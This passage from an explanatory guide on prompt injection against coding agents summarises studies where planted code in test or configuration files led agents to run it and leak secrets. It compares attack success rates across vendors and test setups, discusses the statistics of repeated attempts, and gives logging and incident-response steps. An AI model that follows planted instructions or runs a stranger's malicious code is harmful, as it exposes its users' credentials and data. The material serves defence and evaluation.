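Each row covers about 480 runs. The planted code was in a test file for every task except installation, where it was in a configuration file. An agent is likely to run the planted code when it runs the whole test suite, but may never touch that file when fixing one bug. The agent also seems to have been less suspicious of test files. It warned the user in about 8 per cent of runs when asked to run the tests, compared with 31 per cent when asked to install the project.

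The wording of the request mattered less. Very short, indirect requests reduced the attack's success rate from 24.2 to 19.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. They suggest in one place that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and so discovered the poisoned files. Elsewhere, they describe an example in which the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. The second explanation has better support. Vague requests still aren't a good defence, because the agent was only safer when it did less of the work. Typing errors and careless wording raised the rate by two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

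Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. The warnings often came after the code had run.

A team that tests its agent only on bug fixes could therefore get a much better result than it would on other everyday tasks. The most useful defense is still a sandbox without secrets or open network access, since it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the planted instructions.

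### What the makers' own tests report

Anthropic publishes injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A team whose coding agent also uses a browser or desktop should not rely on the coding result.

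Newer models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two results from the model's July 2026 system card. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own software, none of 129 browser scenarios led to a successful attack. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in the smaller Haiku 5.5 too.

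A newer model may not be safer in every setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. But it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of Claude Code and Codex from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions current on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic.

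| Agent and model | Permission mode | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09 on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03 |

For Codex, these rates correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 runs. The rate was much lower with auto-review, though some of the difference may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes.

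Anthropic presents the evaluation as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of injection, but the second row makes that hard to establish because the models had already resisted nearly all the attacks. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09 per cent means two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode could have prevented at most two attacks. The result is much better evidence of the models' own resistance to injection. It also doesn't contradict the classifier's 17 per cent miss rate on overeager actions, because the classifier had very little to catch.

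Both agents used browser tools that Trajectory Labs supplied, so the test did not include the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic says readers should treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model. OpenAI's model had a higher attack success rate on browser tasks, so the overall rate may not apply to a developer who uses Codex only in a terminal.

The attacks had been tuned against another Claude model, Opus 4.7, and it is hard to know whether this helped or hurt the Claude models in the test. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks transferred from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5, which suggests that related models share weaknesses. That would have put the Claude models at a disadvantage and made their zeros more impressive. But Anthropic may also have trained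 its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. The model has also changed, with GPT-6.2 Sol reaching Codex on 17 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra e Sol arrivano su ChatGPT e Codex* (2026). The Codex figures are therefore best treated as results for the July version.

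### A low rate over many attempts

Suppose an attacker files 200 bug reports for the agent to read, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding as an attack. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are usually not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from another Gray Swan test, which allowed repeated attempts.

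| Attempts | Reported success, per cent | Expected if independent, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99 |

The gap grows because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might succeed 47 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The first attempt would then succeed 4.7 per cent of the time on average, but even unlimited attempts would succeed in at most 10 per cent of scenarios. In the competition, participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The 63 per cent in the bug-report example is therefore an average-case estimate, and the risk for a particular setup could be far higher or lower.

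### What zero successes can show

If 720 independent runs produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper limit. At that rate, all 720 runs would fail about 5 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the limit.

But Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each. If a scenario always gives the same result, the nine repeats add no information and the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4 per cent. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

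N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between repeats, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With N = 720, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, there are effectively about 131 runs, and the upper limit is about 2.3 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since zero successes give no way to estimate ρ.

A team testing its own setup usually learns more from new scenarios than from extra repeats. Ten clean results from one scenario leave an upper limit of about 26 per cent on the attack's success rate, even if the runs are independent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 independent runs without a successful attack. Repeats are still useful, because an attack that works one time in five can easily fail on the first run.

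These limits describe the rate only for scenarios like the ones the team tested, and a real attacker will choose different ones.

### Why studies disagree

Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 25.2 per cent for Claude Code, the lowest of the agents they tested. Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks in auto mode. Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things.

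| Study | What the attacker could change | Choice of attacks | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | One passage of text | People revised them after each reply | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user |
| LivePI | Messages, files, web pages or a repository | Fixed templates, one run each | Harmful action influenced by the attacker |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Any file in the repository | Two fixed versions per location | Dummy secret reached the server |
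| DTap | Prompts, tools, skills or surroundings, alone or combined | An automated attacker tuned them on a substitute agent | Harmful change in the simulated environment |
| Trajectory Labs | Material the agent reached through its tools | Tuned on Opus 4.7 | Irreversible harmful action |

The choice of attacks may matter most. The success rate for the Downloads-folder attack comes from a file that had already been refined. The competition counted every failed experiment by a participant, which lowered its success rates. Equally vulnerable agents could therefore show a low rate in the competition and a high rate against a refined attack.

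The studies also differ in the models and safeguards they tested, and in what they count as an injection. In LivePI's repository cases and in *Beyond the Payload*, much of the danger came from running a stranger's code. Willison (2026) records a similar dispute, in which a reader objected that an August attack was not a classic prompt injection because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. The distinction affects the fix, because a model trained to ignore planted text can still run a malicious program.

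A team choosing between agents will find comparisons within one study more useful than comparisons across studies. The team's own test is more relevant than either when it is deciding what access to give an agent.

### Keep logs before anything goes wrong

Anthropic found its three evaluation incidents by going back through saved transcripts. A team can only do the same if it has kept the records, and they need to cover more than the conversation:

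- The text of every context file, memory note and tool result that entered the context, with its source and the time.
- Every tool call the model requested, and whether the harness ran it, blocked it or asked someone.
- Each approval, including the rule, person or classifier that gave it.
- The versions of the model, harness and plugins, and the permission mode.
- File changes and network connections, recorded by the operating system or proxy.

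The agent should not have write access to the storage for these logs, because an attacker who hijacks the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The logs will contain source code and possibly secrets, so few people should have access to them, and the team has to decide how long to keep them. A month is often too short, because a planted memory note may have no effect for weeks.

Network logs also have gaps. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic records the host name and the amount of data, but not which file left the machine.

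### Respond to a suspected injection

Suppose a developer notices that the agent connected to an unknown address while it was setting up a library. The session is still running. A sensible order of work is:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, stop the agent, and save the logs and a copy of the disk.
2. From another machine, revoke the credentials the agent could have read, starting with those that can publish releases or change production systems.
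3. Check that each old credential no longer works.
4. Search the service providers' logs for any use of those credentials since the session began.
5. Find the planted text, and check which other sessions and colleagues' agents have read it.
6. Inspect the settings, hooks, allow rules, context files, MCP servers and terminal startup files for changes, and restore memory from a copy that predates the incident.
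7. Review all code the agent has written since then, and withdraw any release that includes it.

The second step covers everything the agent could have read, because the transcript may show the command that started a program but not the files the program opened. This usually includes the agent's own login token, SSH keys, package registry tokens and cloud keys. Temporary cloud credentials may need to be handled separately, since deleting the original key doesn't always cancel them. The third step would have helped Cline, which revoked the wrong npm token.

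How much to revoke depends on what the logs show.

| What the logs show | What to revoke or restore |
|---|---|
| The agent read planted text but took no unusual action | Nothing, if the logs are complete; remove the text |
| A control blocked the harmful action | Usually nothing, but check for other routes the agent tried |
| The agent ran unknown code | Every credential the code could reach |
| Data went to an unknown address | The same credentials, and treat any readable private file as leaked |
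| The agent changed settings, context files or memory | The changed files, and any credential exposed in later sessions |
| The logs are missing or incomplete | Everything within the agent's reach |

Revoking a dozen credentials can stop builds and lock colleagues out for a day. But an attacker can use a stolen publishing token within minutes, so waiting for proof is a poor choice for the most powerful credentials. A read-only token for a public service can wait until someone has checked the logs. The decision is much easier if the team already has a list of the agent's credentials, with an owner and replacement instructions for each.

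Before putting the agent back into use, the team should rebuild its machine from a clean image and recreate the attack with a harmless target action. If that action still succeeds, the repair has failed. Otherwise, the team can keep the scenario in its regular test set to check whether later updates bring the problem back.
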